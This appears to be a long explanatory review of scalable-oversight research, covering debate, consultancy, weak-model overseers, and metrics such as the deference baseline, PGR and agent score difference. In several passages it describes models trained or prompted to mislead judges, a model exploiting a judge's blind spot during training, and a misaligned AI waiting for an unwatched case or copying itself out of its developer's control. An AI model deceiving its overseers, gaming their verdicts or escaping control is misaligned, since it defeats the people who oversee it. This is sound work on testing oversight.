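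Studies can detect smaller differences than these by comparing people's answers before and after a debate, or by comparing a single group with a fixed number, such as the model's known accuracy. *Confirmation bias* planned its sample of 192 for the second kind of comparison, in which it could expect to detect a gap of about four points. It could not expect to detect a gap that small between people who had read opposing arguments (73% accurate) and people who hadn't (69%), so the lack of a significant difference there is only weak evidence that the arguments don't help.

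Getting more judgements from the same people soon stops helping. If the correlation between a person's judgements is 0.05, that person can't contribute more than the equivalent of 20 independent judgements, however many questions they answer. The raters recruited by Shi and colleagues averaged 86 judgements each, which would count as about 16 at that correlation. Questions cause a similar problem, because people tend to fail on the same hard ones. A study that uses 20 questions can't show much about other questions, even with thousands of participants. Xu and colleagues recruited about 420 people but tested their two forms of help on only 122 questions.

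### Preregistration and cost

Researchers can analyse a human study in many ways, such as dropping participants who worked too fast, analysing only the hard questions, or measuring confidence instead of accuracy. If they choose the analysis after seeing the data, they are likely to find something that looks significant. Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size, exclusions and analyses beforehand.

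For the conversation experiment in *Confirmation bias*, for example, the researchers registered eight hypotheses and a rule for replacing participants who averaged less than two minutes a question or failed more than three comprehension questions. They later corrected logical errors in the plan, and because some of the planned statistical models didn't produce usable results, they also reported simpler ones. Readers can see from the plan that the one benefit of opposing arguments came from an unplanned analysis, so it is a hypothesis for another experiment to test.

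The cost depends mostly on how long each judgement takes. Rahman and colleagues spent $1,973 on their survey, or about $29 for each of the 68 judges they kept, before anyone had judged a claim. They paid about $16 an hour, and each session took about 11 minutes. At those rates, the worked example's two groups would cost about $10,600 in wages, or $14,000 with Prolific's fee of one third. If each judgement required 20 minutes of online research at $17.50, as in the second experiment in *Confirmation bias*, the total would be $63,000.

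Ethics review and informed consent take time too. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ethics review and gave participants no consent form or content warning, even though some of the material was about deception and harmful acts.

Training an advanced system on human judgements could require far more people than testing a method does. Irving and Askell thought it might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and up to tens of millions of short interactions.

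## Weak models in place of human overseers

Experiments with people are slow. Khan and colleagues spent five weeks refining their procedure with human judges and four more on the main test, and the judges worked for over a thousand hours. In artificial sandwiching, where a weaker model replaces the non-expert, researchers with a working setup can test a new protocol in a few hours. They can also collect far more data. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human judgements and more than 75,000 by models. Kenton and colleagues used only model judges. Researchers make a similar substitution when they train a strong model on a weaker one's labels.

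A 2022 proposal for artificial sandwiching gave two examples. In one, a small chat model judges debates between two more capable models on MMLU's exam questions, with one debater arguing for a wrong answer. Better debate rules should lead the judge to the right answer more often. In the other, a model with a short context window questions a model with a longer one about a long document. The questioner's prompt includes a warning that the other model isn't always trustworthy and needs thorough cross-examination.

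The proposal's author still gave priority to experiments with people. Using a model as the overseer gives researchers no practice in organising human work, or in dealing with the particular ways a model's aims may differ from a person's.

### Giving the two models different aims

Bowman and colleagues' version of sandwiching needs a model that may not do what its overseer wants. But a small and a large version of the same chatbot have had similar training, so it is unclear whether their aims differ. If they differ only in ability, the small model can simply ask the large one to do the task and accept the result. The small model might still catch a mistake, but it would often be wrong when it disagreed. To test more than its ability to catch mistakes, researchers have to give the two models conflicting aims.

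The usual way is to assign a model a wrong answer to defend, as in debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues forbade their debaters to concede and made each argue from one consistent view of the topic, even when it contradicted the model's own knowledge. They feared that models trained to be truthful might otherwise converge on the same position. This approach suits only protocols built around opposing sides.

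A model told to defend a wrong answer may also be bad at deceiving. Khan and colleagues note that their models had been trained in ways that favour honesty, and that debate may not work with deceptive models. When they had consultants write several arguments and kept the most persuasive one, consultants became relatively better at defending wrong answers, and the judge's accuracy fell.

Researchers can also reward a model for misleading the overseer. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes training a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that a verifier model would accept, while the verifier learned to reject them. The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. But the planted flaws became more localised, and people working under a time limit found them harder to spot, which an experiment with only the model verifier would not have shown.

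A third option is to give the assistant a fault that the researchers control. One commenter on the 2022 proposal suggested doing this in chess. The expert is a strong engine, the assistant is a faulty copy of it, and the overseer is an engine of the same size with less training. The weak engine plays against itself, requests a move from the assistant every few turns, and then trains on the resulting games. If it reaches the expert's strength, it has learned to use an unreliable adviser. In the simplest version, the assistant suggests a random move with a set probability, which researchers can raise until oversight fails.

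However, random faults are easy to filter out. Suppose that 40% of the suggestions are random, and that the weak engine asks five times and takes the most common reply. Random moves seldom coincide, so the engine would get the expert's move about 91% of the time. If the faulty replies all recommended the same bad move, it would get the expert's move only 68% of the time. If the assistant decided once for each position whether to mislead, asking again wouldn't help, and the figure would stay at 60%.

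The commenter also suggested taking the bad moves from a model trained to lose in ways a weak player wouldn't notice. This is more realistic, but the sabotage still comes at random moments, whereas a model with its own aims might wait for the positions that matter most. The commenter conceded that the proposal more or less reduces the problem to learning from a noisy signal. The original proposer wasn't sure this problem was specific to alignment.

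Another commenter objected that artificial sandwiching can leave out the most interesting part, which is getting information about what a person wants from that person to the AI. A debate about a multiple-choice question skips this step, since everyone already knows what a good answer would be. The commenter proposed giving the small model a goal that the large model can't see, then testing whether their interaction produces a large model that pursues it. Zhou and colleagues came close to this with simulated website customers. But a simulated customer has a complete list of requirements from the start, while real customers may work out what they want only when they see a draft.

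### The same debates with human and model judges

Carro and colleagues tested how well models stand in for people by giving both the same kind of debates. Each of their ten topics had a true and a false general statement, and ten pairs of more specific statements that fitted them. For instance, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also think the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, when in fact it banned such flights.

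People reported which general statement they believed, and the researchers randomly dropped some people from any side that was too large. Since most models already had the correct information, the researchers assigned them true or false beliefs, usually in their instructions. They also tried demographic personas and "persona capping" with three small open models. Persona capping adjusts a model's internal activity to resemble that of a character such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying.

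Models answered in line with their assigned beliefs more often than people did with their real ones. Before any debate, 87% of the models' specific answers fitted the general belief in their instructions, compared with 67% of people's. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after reading a debate, with all the models' beliefs set by instruction.

| Judge | True general belief | False general belief | All |
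|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7 → 70.2 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 41.3 → 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 | 50.3 → 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 53.8 → 60.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 | 52.3 → 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5 → 74.1 | 44.7 → 13.5 | 63.1 → 43.8 |

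Debate helped people mainly by correcting false beliefs, but people who started with a false belief still ended below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief they had been given. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o changed in the same directions as people.

The human result comes from only 92 people. A rough calculation from the number who changed their minds in each direction gives a range of about 7 to 26 points for the true gain. That is clearly better than Claude Sonnet 4's small loss, but not clearly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 10 points. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the model, and "weaker models" is too broad a category to compare with people.

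Consultancy did not make people more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4 with no assigned belief became less accurate after consultancy (84.4% to 76.6%) and probably after debate too (85.3% to 79.0%, not significant), and its confidence fell slightly. Researchers using only this judge would have found no advantage for debate. The human evidence for preferring debate is also weaker than it looks. The two groups' final accuracies differ by nine points, which could easily be chance with only 92 and 80 people, though the difference in their accuracy gains is clearer.

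Some of the small models' failures had little to do with what the arguments said. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models trained to answer questions directly may have little practice at judging debates.

### Panels of judges

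Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Individuals in these groups gained about 13 points on average, so voting contributed only part of the majority's 19-point gain. Live discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), though it made them more confident.

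Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gained little from voting (50.5% to 53.8%, not significant). When they had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during discussion, because panels whose majority had started with the true belief often gave up the right answer or failed to agree. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three. Discussion helped seven-judge panels that mixed different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But these judges also had different demographic personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

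Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) report in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeatedly sampling a judge adds little when its errors are correlated. So 75,000 model judgements contain much less information than 75,000 independent ones would, especially as they all concern the same 100 pairs of statements.

Confidence also related to accuracy differently in people and models. Keeping only the human judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but discarded nearly three quarters of the judgements. In the model panels, confidence followed the assigned belief, so judges with a false belief were less confident when they were right. A protocol that sends low-confidence cases to an expert could therefore work with people but fail with these models.

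The comparison is also limited because the questions test unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning, and because no subject experts checked the statements. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. People lacked the facts, but most of the models already had them and were instructed to believe otherwise. The experiment therefore compares people with models and also compares learning something new with overriding an instruction.

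### Checking whether a model is a good substitute

Hiding a text puts people and models in a more similar position. In the hidden-story debates by Khan and colleagues, both did better with debate than with consultancy, by 10 points for people and 22 for the model. In this setting, testing with a model would have identified the better protocol but overstated its advantage for people.

A model can be as accurate as people without judging as they do. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same COVID-19 claims and debates as their human judges. The model was right 69.8% of the time and people 70.1%, but their answers matched in only 67.9% of cases. Two judges with these accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree 58% of the time. After consultancy, agreement was 52.2%, about what coin flips would produce. Giving the model personas that matched the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs raised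 agreement after consultancy to 64.7%, but agreement after debate stayed about the same. The personas also raised the model's accuracy after debate to up to 78.5%, which makes it a worse substitute if the aim is to learn where people fail.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators. The test compares the model with at least three people on 50 to 100 examples. It leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person does, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the people.

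That test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by repeatedly drawing a few human labels for each item and replacing one with the model's. If agreement among the human labels is *R*, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the default rule for panels of three lets agreement fall by at most 0.1 × (1 − *R*) after the replacement. With *R* at 0.6, agreement must stay above 0.56, with enough data to rule out luck. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the combinations of model and task, or 47% when each used its best prompt. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is weak evidence that a model would pass on another.

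These tests measure how well a model reproduces the judgements people share, which is what researchers want when they need labels. In oversight experiments, a model also has to make the mistakes people make. A model can pass the tests by being closer to the consensus than a typical person, and then catch errors that most people would miss. It can also agree well with people while applying different standards. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) reports that some models matched human levels of agreement when rating debate speeches, but strong models tended to give lower scores than people did.

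A weak model is most useful for finding faults in a procedure and for choosing which versions to try with people. It should lack the information that the people it replaces lack, do worse alone than the stronger model, and give the same answer whichever argument comes first. Researchers should also try more than one judge, because Yang and colleagues found that replacing the judge can change the scores given to the same answers.

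The follow-up should give people and models the same transcripts, including some from protocols that failed with models. If researchers test people only on protocols that worked with models, they will miss methods like debate in Carro's experiment, which helped people but not Claude Sonnet 4. They should compare how people and models rank the protocols, which false arguments each accepts, and whether confidence predicts accuracy. By the standard formula, detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy requires about 350 independent human judgements per protocol.

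Testing with people is particularly important when a method is meant to make a model's work easier for people to follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a system in which one model solves school mathematics problems and another rewrites the solutions so that a verifier can check them. The system solved 56.9% of the problems, compared with 22.3% for one trained by a method similar to the earlier prover-verifier game. The rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured, but the researchers did not test whether people could follow them or find a planted mistake.

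## Measuring how well an oversight method works

Most oversight studies report overseer accuracy, the share of questions the overseer gets right. When the model is usually right, this is a poor measure of oversight. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions and gets 80 right. An overseer who always agrees with it scores 80% and catches none of its 20 mistakes. Another overseer who corrects ten of the mistakes but also rejects eight of the right answers scores 82%, only two points higher.

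The gain over unaided overseers has the same weakness. If both people would have scored 55% alone, the first gains 25 points by giving up their own judgement, while the second gains 27. Participants in the conversation experiment in *Confirmation bias* gained 16 points, but they would have gained 20 by accepting every answer.

### The deference baseline

The deference baseline is the accuracy an overseer would get by always accepting the model's answer. Let *m* be the share of questions the model gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the overseer catches, and *r* the share of its right answers that the overseer wrongly rejects. On two-option questions, the overseer's accuracy is

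*m*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *m*)*c*.

This is higher than *m* only if

*c*/*r* > *m*/(1 − *m*).

If a model is right 80% of the time, the overseer's rate of catching mistakes must therefore be more than four times their rate of rejecting right answers. It must be more than 19 times as high if the model is right 95% of the time, and more than 99 times as high at 99%. An overseer who catches half of the mistakes must reject fewer than 12.5% of the right answers when the model is 80% accurate, and fewer than about 0.5% when it is 99% accurate.

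In *Confirmation bias*, participants saw answers from a model that was right 75% of the time. They overcame 37.5% of its wrong answers and rejected about 18% of its right ones. The first rate was about twice the second, but it had to be more than three times the second for participants to be more accurate than the model alone.

### Splitting accuracy by whether the model was right

An overseer that fails to beat the baseline can still be useful. The table adds a more suspicious overseer to the two in the first example. In its last column, accepting a wrong answer counts as five times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

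| Overseer | Mistakes caught (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0.44 | 100 |
| Selective | 10 | 8 | 82 | 0.71 | 58 |
| Suspicious | 16 | 20 | 76 | 0.70 | 40 |

The suspicious overseer is the least accurate but does the least harm. Readers can do this calculation for their own purposes only if a study reports both rates.

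Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 as a compromise because accuracy rewards judges who default to one verdict. For each verdict ("right" or "wrong"), they double the number of times the judge used it correctly, then divide by that doubled number plus the number of times the judge used it wrongly or failed to use it when it applied. The score is the average of the two results, so a judge who never says "wrong" gets zero for that half.

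Elasky and colleagues consider approving a wrong answer a more serious error in training than rejecting a correct one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. In the three model pairs where debate helped, it lowered the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with consultancy, while the rate of wrongful rejections stayed about the same.

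Splitting results by whether the model chose the right answer can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy, in which a model argues for the answer it chooses, with open debate, in which a second model argues against that answer. Judges did somewhat worse in open debate when the first model was right, and much better when it was wrong. But on questions about a hidden article, the first model chose the right answer 88% of the time, so open consultancy had the higher overall accuracy.

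An overseer's measured success also depends on whether the wrong answers are the model's own or assigned by the experimenters. Kenton's judges were less likely to reject wrong answers the consultant had chosen than ones the experimenters had assigned. The researchers suspect that the questions a model gets wrong by itself are harder than average. If so, a study that assigns wrong answers at random overstates how many of the model's own mistakes an overseer would catch.

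### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced a measure that compares a method with both a lower and an upper limit. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If weak overseers score 60%, the method scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. The method seems to have provided half of the improvement needed. But if the model alone is right 80% of the time, deferring to it would have given a PGR of 20/30, or 0.67. Replacing the weak score in the formula with this 80% deference baseline changes the method's result from 0.5 to −0.5.

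Burns and colleagues at OpenAI designed PGR for a different kind of experiment. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those imperfect labels. The "method" score was this large model's score. The ceiling was the large model's score when trained on correct labels instead, which they describe as representing everything it knows. PGR therefore measures how far the large model trained on imperfect labels surpassed the small model.

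In an experiment with people, the ceiling could be the experts' own accuracy or the accuracy of a model trained under their supervision, and the choice affects the result. In the 2022 trial, people working with the model recovered 0.55 of the gap on MMLU if the ceiling is the published estimate of expert accuracy, 90%. With a ceiling of 85%, they would have recovered 0.65.

PGR is also unstable when the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is small. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the weak model beats the ceiling, which happened in some of its tests. Two of the paper's ceilings on school mathematics problems were only 7.4% and 12.6%, so a one-point change in the method's score would change PGR by at least 0.08. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found the differences in PGR between weak models uninformative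 and relied on test accuracy instead. Studies that use PGR should also report the three scores used to calculate it.

### Agent score difference

A developer who trains a model on an overseer's verdicts needs to know whether the verdicts reward honesty. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for this. Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much better a model scores with the judge by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

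ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the model has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the model has argued for that one. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms.

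The two probabilities add up to 1.4 because they come from different runs, one in which the model tells the truth and one in which the same model lies about the same question. A judge who hears only one of the arguments can find either convincing. In Rahman and colleagues' study, human judges sided with truthful consultants in about 84% of sessions and with lying ones in about 63%. If we treat these shares as probabilities, ASD is again 0.29.

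The probabilities do add up to 1 in simultaneous debate between identical debaters, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater counts as the model under test. ASD is then another way of expressing judge accuracy.

The clearest argument for ASD comes from OpenTrust, a deliberately useless protocol in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In a trial on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would make a weak judge more than 90% accurate with no oversight. Its ASD is zero, because the judge believes the model equally whether it tells the truth or lies (log 1 − log 1 = 0).

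ASD can also mislead, because its logarithmic version depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A judge who believes truthful models with probability 0.02 and liars with probability 0.015 also produces an ASD of 0.29, although nobody could get a usable answer from that judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on squared errors in their experiments, mainly to avoid infinite values when a probability is zero. As printed, their formula simplifies to twice the difference between the probabilities, which gives 0.4 for the first judge and 0.01 for the second.

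They also define an expected agent score, which measures how persuasive the model is overall. It is the average of log *p*(true) and log *p*(false), weighted by how often the model would argue for each side. The weights can be equal, as in ordinary consultancy, or follow the incentive. In the 0.8 and 0.6 example, a model that responds moderately to the incentive would argue for the true side about 57% of the time and have an expected score of −0.35. A model that always took the more rewarding side would argue for the true side every time and score −0.22.

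A single ASD applies only to the models in the experiment, which may soon be out of date. Researchers can plot ASD against expected agent score for several models to see whether honesty's advantage grows or shrinks as models become more persuasive.

### Can a prompted model stand in for a dishonest one?

To calculate ASD, researchers need an honest and a dishonest version of the same model, which they create by telling the model which answer to defend. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on current models playing both parts reasonably well.

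Honesty training may make models bad at lying, so Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their work with models trained only to be helpful. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which used 145 scenarios, found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. A model that knows the right answer would therefore argue more persuasively for it than for a wrong one.

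Such a handicap makes ASD too high. If a practised liar could raise the judge's belief in the false answer from 0.6 to 0.75, ASD would fall from 0.29 to 0.06, and at 0.85 it would be negative. A low ASD from prompted models is therefore better evidence than a high one, because a protocol that can't favour truth over clumsy lies will hardly do better against skilled ones. Comparisons between protocols are safer, but only if the handicap affects each protocol equally.

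### Open consultancy as a baseline

Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed training the consultant to persuade. In ordinary consultancy, the model is randomly assigned a side to defend, and its reward would be the probability the overseer gives to that side. On a new question after training, the overseer again hears the model argue for a randomly chosen side, then decides. In Roger's version, the model chooses which side to defend, both during and after training. After training, its choice is the final answer, so the overseer is no longer needed.

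This resembles the deference baseline, except that the model is rewarded for convincing the overseer. Such a model should choose the side that is easier to defend. If the best argument for the truth is more convincing than the best argument for the falsehood, which is the same condition that makes ASD positive, even a model inclined to mislead gets more reward by telling the truth. A consultant that only gives its opinion may be right because its developers trained it to be honest, and we then learn nothing from its accuracy about whether the overseer could keep a dishonest consultant in check.

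Roger expected open consultancy to be hard to beat, partly because it can remove noise in the overseer's judgement. Roger's first toy model assumes that true arguments are slightly more convincing on average than false ones, but the overseer's reactions vary widely and unpredictably. If the standard deviation is five times the gap between the averages, the true argument wins a direct comparison only about 56% of the time. An AI that can't predict the variation still does best by always arguing for the truth, so it always chooses the right answer. Roger put a 70% probability on trained open consultancy beating debate on the QuALITY stories.

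One commenter objected that the toy model treats an argument as equally convincing with or without an opponent. A skilled consultant could give a non-expert an equally plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational. In a debate, each side could rebut the other, and the false argument might fail. If the false side is more convincing when heard alone, a misleading consultant will choose it every time, whereas random assignment would at least make the consultant argue for the truth on half of the questions. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable models, but thought that only experiments could show when this begins to matter.

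A researcher who had run consultancy experiments defended the even split between right and wrong answers because it lets the overseer start with no information, which makes it easier to measure how much information each protocol supplies. If the consultant is right 90% of the time, overseers can defer to it, and differences between protocols become hard to see. The researcher also thought the fair comparison for open consultancy was a debate-trained model that also chooses its own answer. Roger accepted the even split as a way to find faults in a protocol, but open consultancy is the better test of whether a protocol is worth using.

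Published studies have mostly used an easier version, in which the consultant chooses its answer but has no special training in persuasion. In a comment on the study by Kenton and colleagues, Roger wrote that testing the trained version would probably require fine-tuning. Even the easier version is a demanding baseline. *Confirmation bias* stated in 2025 that there was no known published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol had outperformed open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

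### Calibration

Overseers who know when they are likely to be wrong can pass those cases on to someone else. But their confidence can match their accuracy even if they don't check any answers. If a model is right 75% of the time, an overseer who gives every answer a 75% probability of being right is perfectly calibrated but never catches a mistake. Besides calibration, studies should therefore report whether overseers are less confident in the wrong answers they accept than in the right ones.

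The Brier score is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so it reflects both accuracy and confidence, and lower is better. It can still favour people who defer to the model. In the conversation experiment in *Confirmation bias*, people who had not read opposing arguments scored 0.329, compared with 0.376 for those who had, although the second group did better when the model was wrong. The first group usually deferred to the model with high confidence, and the model was usually right. Reporting separate Brier scores for when the model was right and when it was wrong would reveal this pattern.

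Miscalibrated overseers can also make the models they train miscalibrated. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that a strong model's calibration depends partly on that of the weak model supervising it.

### Cost per judgement

The cost of catching a mistake matters more than the cost of a judgement. It equals the cost per judgement divided by *c*(1 − *m*), where *c* is the share of the model's mistakes that the overseer catches and *m* is the model's accuracy. In *Confirmation bias*, 20 minutes of online research cost $17.50 a question. At that rate, an overseer who catches half of the mistakes of a model that is wrong 25% of the time costs $140 per mistake caught. If the model is wrong only 5% of the time, the cost rises to $700.

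Researchers should also give protocols similar amounts of computation when comparing them. Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate beat consultancy on programming problems only because it used more computation. They gave consultancy a second independent consultant, but debate still did better. They also found that the critic's opening statement provided nearly all of debate's benefit. In the pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so using one critique instead would have saved computation.

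*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a two-stage review to save money. A cheap auditor inspects every answer, and an expensive judge reviews all the answers the auditor flags plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the auditor flags 120 of these along with 80 correct ones. If the judge also reviews a random 5% of the other 800, it reviews 240 answers in total instead of 1,000. The sample will contain only about four of the 80 wrong answers the auditor missed, but it is needed to estimate how many the auditor missed. The paper warns that the judge may be more or less accurate on the selected answers than on answers in general.

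### Worst-case error

An average can hide a rare failure that matters more than all the others. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work examine the lowest ASDs a protocol produces, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the overseer might let an AI system copy itself out of its developer's control.

Researchers can also set a limit on errors and measure the downsides of staying within it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) did this with 300 software tasks, each repeated five times. A misaligned option was available in about 30% of cases and was rated the most useful, so the overseers had to reject what looked like the best choice. With a target of 20% misaligned outcomes, the method blocked 32.8% of misaligned attempts and fell back on a default option in 21.1% of all cases. With a target of 5%, it blocked 78.7% but used the default in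 66.5% of cases, and 6.3% of outcomes were still misaligned.

Very low error rates are hard to demonstrate by testing. If an overseer makes *n* independent judgements without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 judgements without a serious failure, the true rate could still be one in 100, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such judgements. Even that result would apply only to cases like those in the test, and a model with harmful goals could hold back until a different kind of case came up.

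## Comparing oversight methods under the same conditions

Two studies of debate took questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but their results can't be compared. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues used faulty computer programs as the wrong answers, whereas Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write plausible wrong solutions. The judges were different models, and only the second study gave some debaters a calculator. The first study counted correct verdicts, while the second measured ASD, which is how much better a model scores by arguing for the truth.

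Baselines vary too, from quotations alone to consultants who defend an assigned answer or choose their own. Details as small as the judge's prompt can also affect results. When Elasky and colleagues gave one judge a simpler prompt, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge did better with consultancy and about the same with debate. If a new prompt can nearly halve the gain with the same models and questions, we can learn very little about two papers' protocols from a difference of a few points between their results.

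### What a shared framework holds constant

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues wrote SOlib, a software package for testing different protocols in the same way. An agent is a model that receives the question, the conversation so far and the answer it has to defend. The protocol sets who speaks, in what order, and whether the agent has an opponent. At the end, the judge gives a probability for each answer. The software runs every question once for each answer and calculates ASD from the two results. To test a new protocol, a researcher only has to write the code for the conversation.

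The package can also score a judge who hears no arguments. This baseline is poor for accuracy but useful for ASD, because it shows how strongly training would favour the truth if it only rewarded agents for agreeing with what the judge already believed.

The researchers demonstrated the package on 100 GSM8K questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge never had a calculator. The table gives the squared-error version of ASD, where 2 is the best possible score and 0 means lying works as well as telling the truth.

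| Protocol | What the judge receives | ASD |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | Arguments for both answers | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| No interaction | The question and the two answers | 1.24 |
| One-sided argument | One argument for the assigned answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | One model's case and its replies to the judge's questions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Simultaneous debate raised the judge's average probability for the true answer from about 81% with no interaction to about 85%, a smaller gain than it may look from the ASD scores. We can calculate these probabilities from the scores because this version of ASD is twice the difference between two probabilities. Consultancy did much worse. Judges found a truthful consultant only 14 to 18 percentage points more believable than a lying one, compared with 61 points for the one-sided argument.

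Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that letting the judge ask questions makes the judge easier to manipulate. But the agents' instructions also differed. The prompt for the consultants, whom the judge could question, said that their only goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. The prompt for the one-sided argument told agents to argue as well as they could and said that an opponent would argue the other side. Some of the difference in how easily the judge was manipulated may therefore come from the wording of the prompts. Such differences in wording can still occur in a shared framework, though they are easy to find there.

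The experiment is also very small, and the researchers present it as a demonstration. They found that more persuasive debaters had higher ASDs, which would be encouraging for future models, but each trend line is based on only five agents. For consultancy, the slope ranged from −7.2 to 6.8, depending on the number of turns and who spoke first.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, with nine tasks, 128 questions per task, four judge models and about five million model calls. Three tasks hid an article from the judge. Five other text tasks hid nothing and covered exam subjects, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. The last task used questions with pictures. The six protocols were debate, consultancy, an open version of each, and the judge answering alone with or without the article.

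Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every type of task, though the researchers concede that consultancy is a weak baseline. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when an article was hidden from the judge, and made no significant difference on the questions with pictures. Every judge did best when it could read the article, so an overseer who can get the evidence directly should do that.

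Most changes to the debates had little effect. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and showing them the most persuasive of four arguments didn't help. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than Khan and colleagues had found.

The researchers also read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 on logic puzzles, the judge itself made a reasoning error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. Better debaters would probably not have prevented these mistakes. In 6 of the other 12, which concerned common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited this.

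### A cooperative alternative

Fixed-model tests of protocols other than debate and consultancy are rare. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a protocol in which two models that disagree look for the specific claim behind their disagreement. Each may then switch to the other's answer, and a weaker judge reads the discussion. The test used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models was right.

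Averaged over two pairs of models and two judges, accuracy was 62.1% with this protocol and 49.2% with debate. Showing the judge separate arguments from both models, without any discussion, gave 57.0%. Judges answering alone got 19.6%, but they had to choose from the full list of options. Picking blindly between the two models' answers would give 50%, so debate did no better than that. Always siding with the more accurate model of each pair would have given 64.6%, although a real overseer may not know which model that is.

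The judge also had little to do in the cooperative protocol. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason honestly, so their result is evidence that honest models can often settle a disagreement correctly, but we can't infer from it what would happen if both tried to mislead the judge.

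### Fixed models and training

All of these experiments used fixed models, so they show how often a judge reaches the right verdict about models as they are. In training, the judge's verdicts become rewards, and the model changes in ways that earn more reward.

A judge might reject 95% of wrong answers but nearly always approve one that claims experts have checked it. If only one wrong answer in 1,000 contains such a claim, the weakness will barely affect the results of a test with a fixed model. But a model in training may happen to make the claim, earn a reward for it and start adding it to every answer. The unchanged judge would then approve nearly all of the model's wrong answers.

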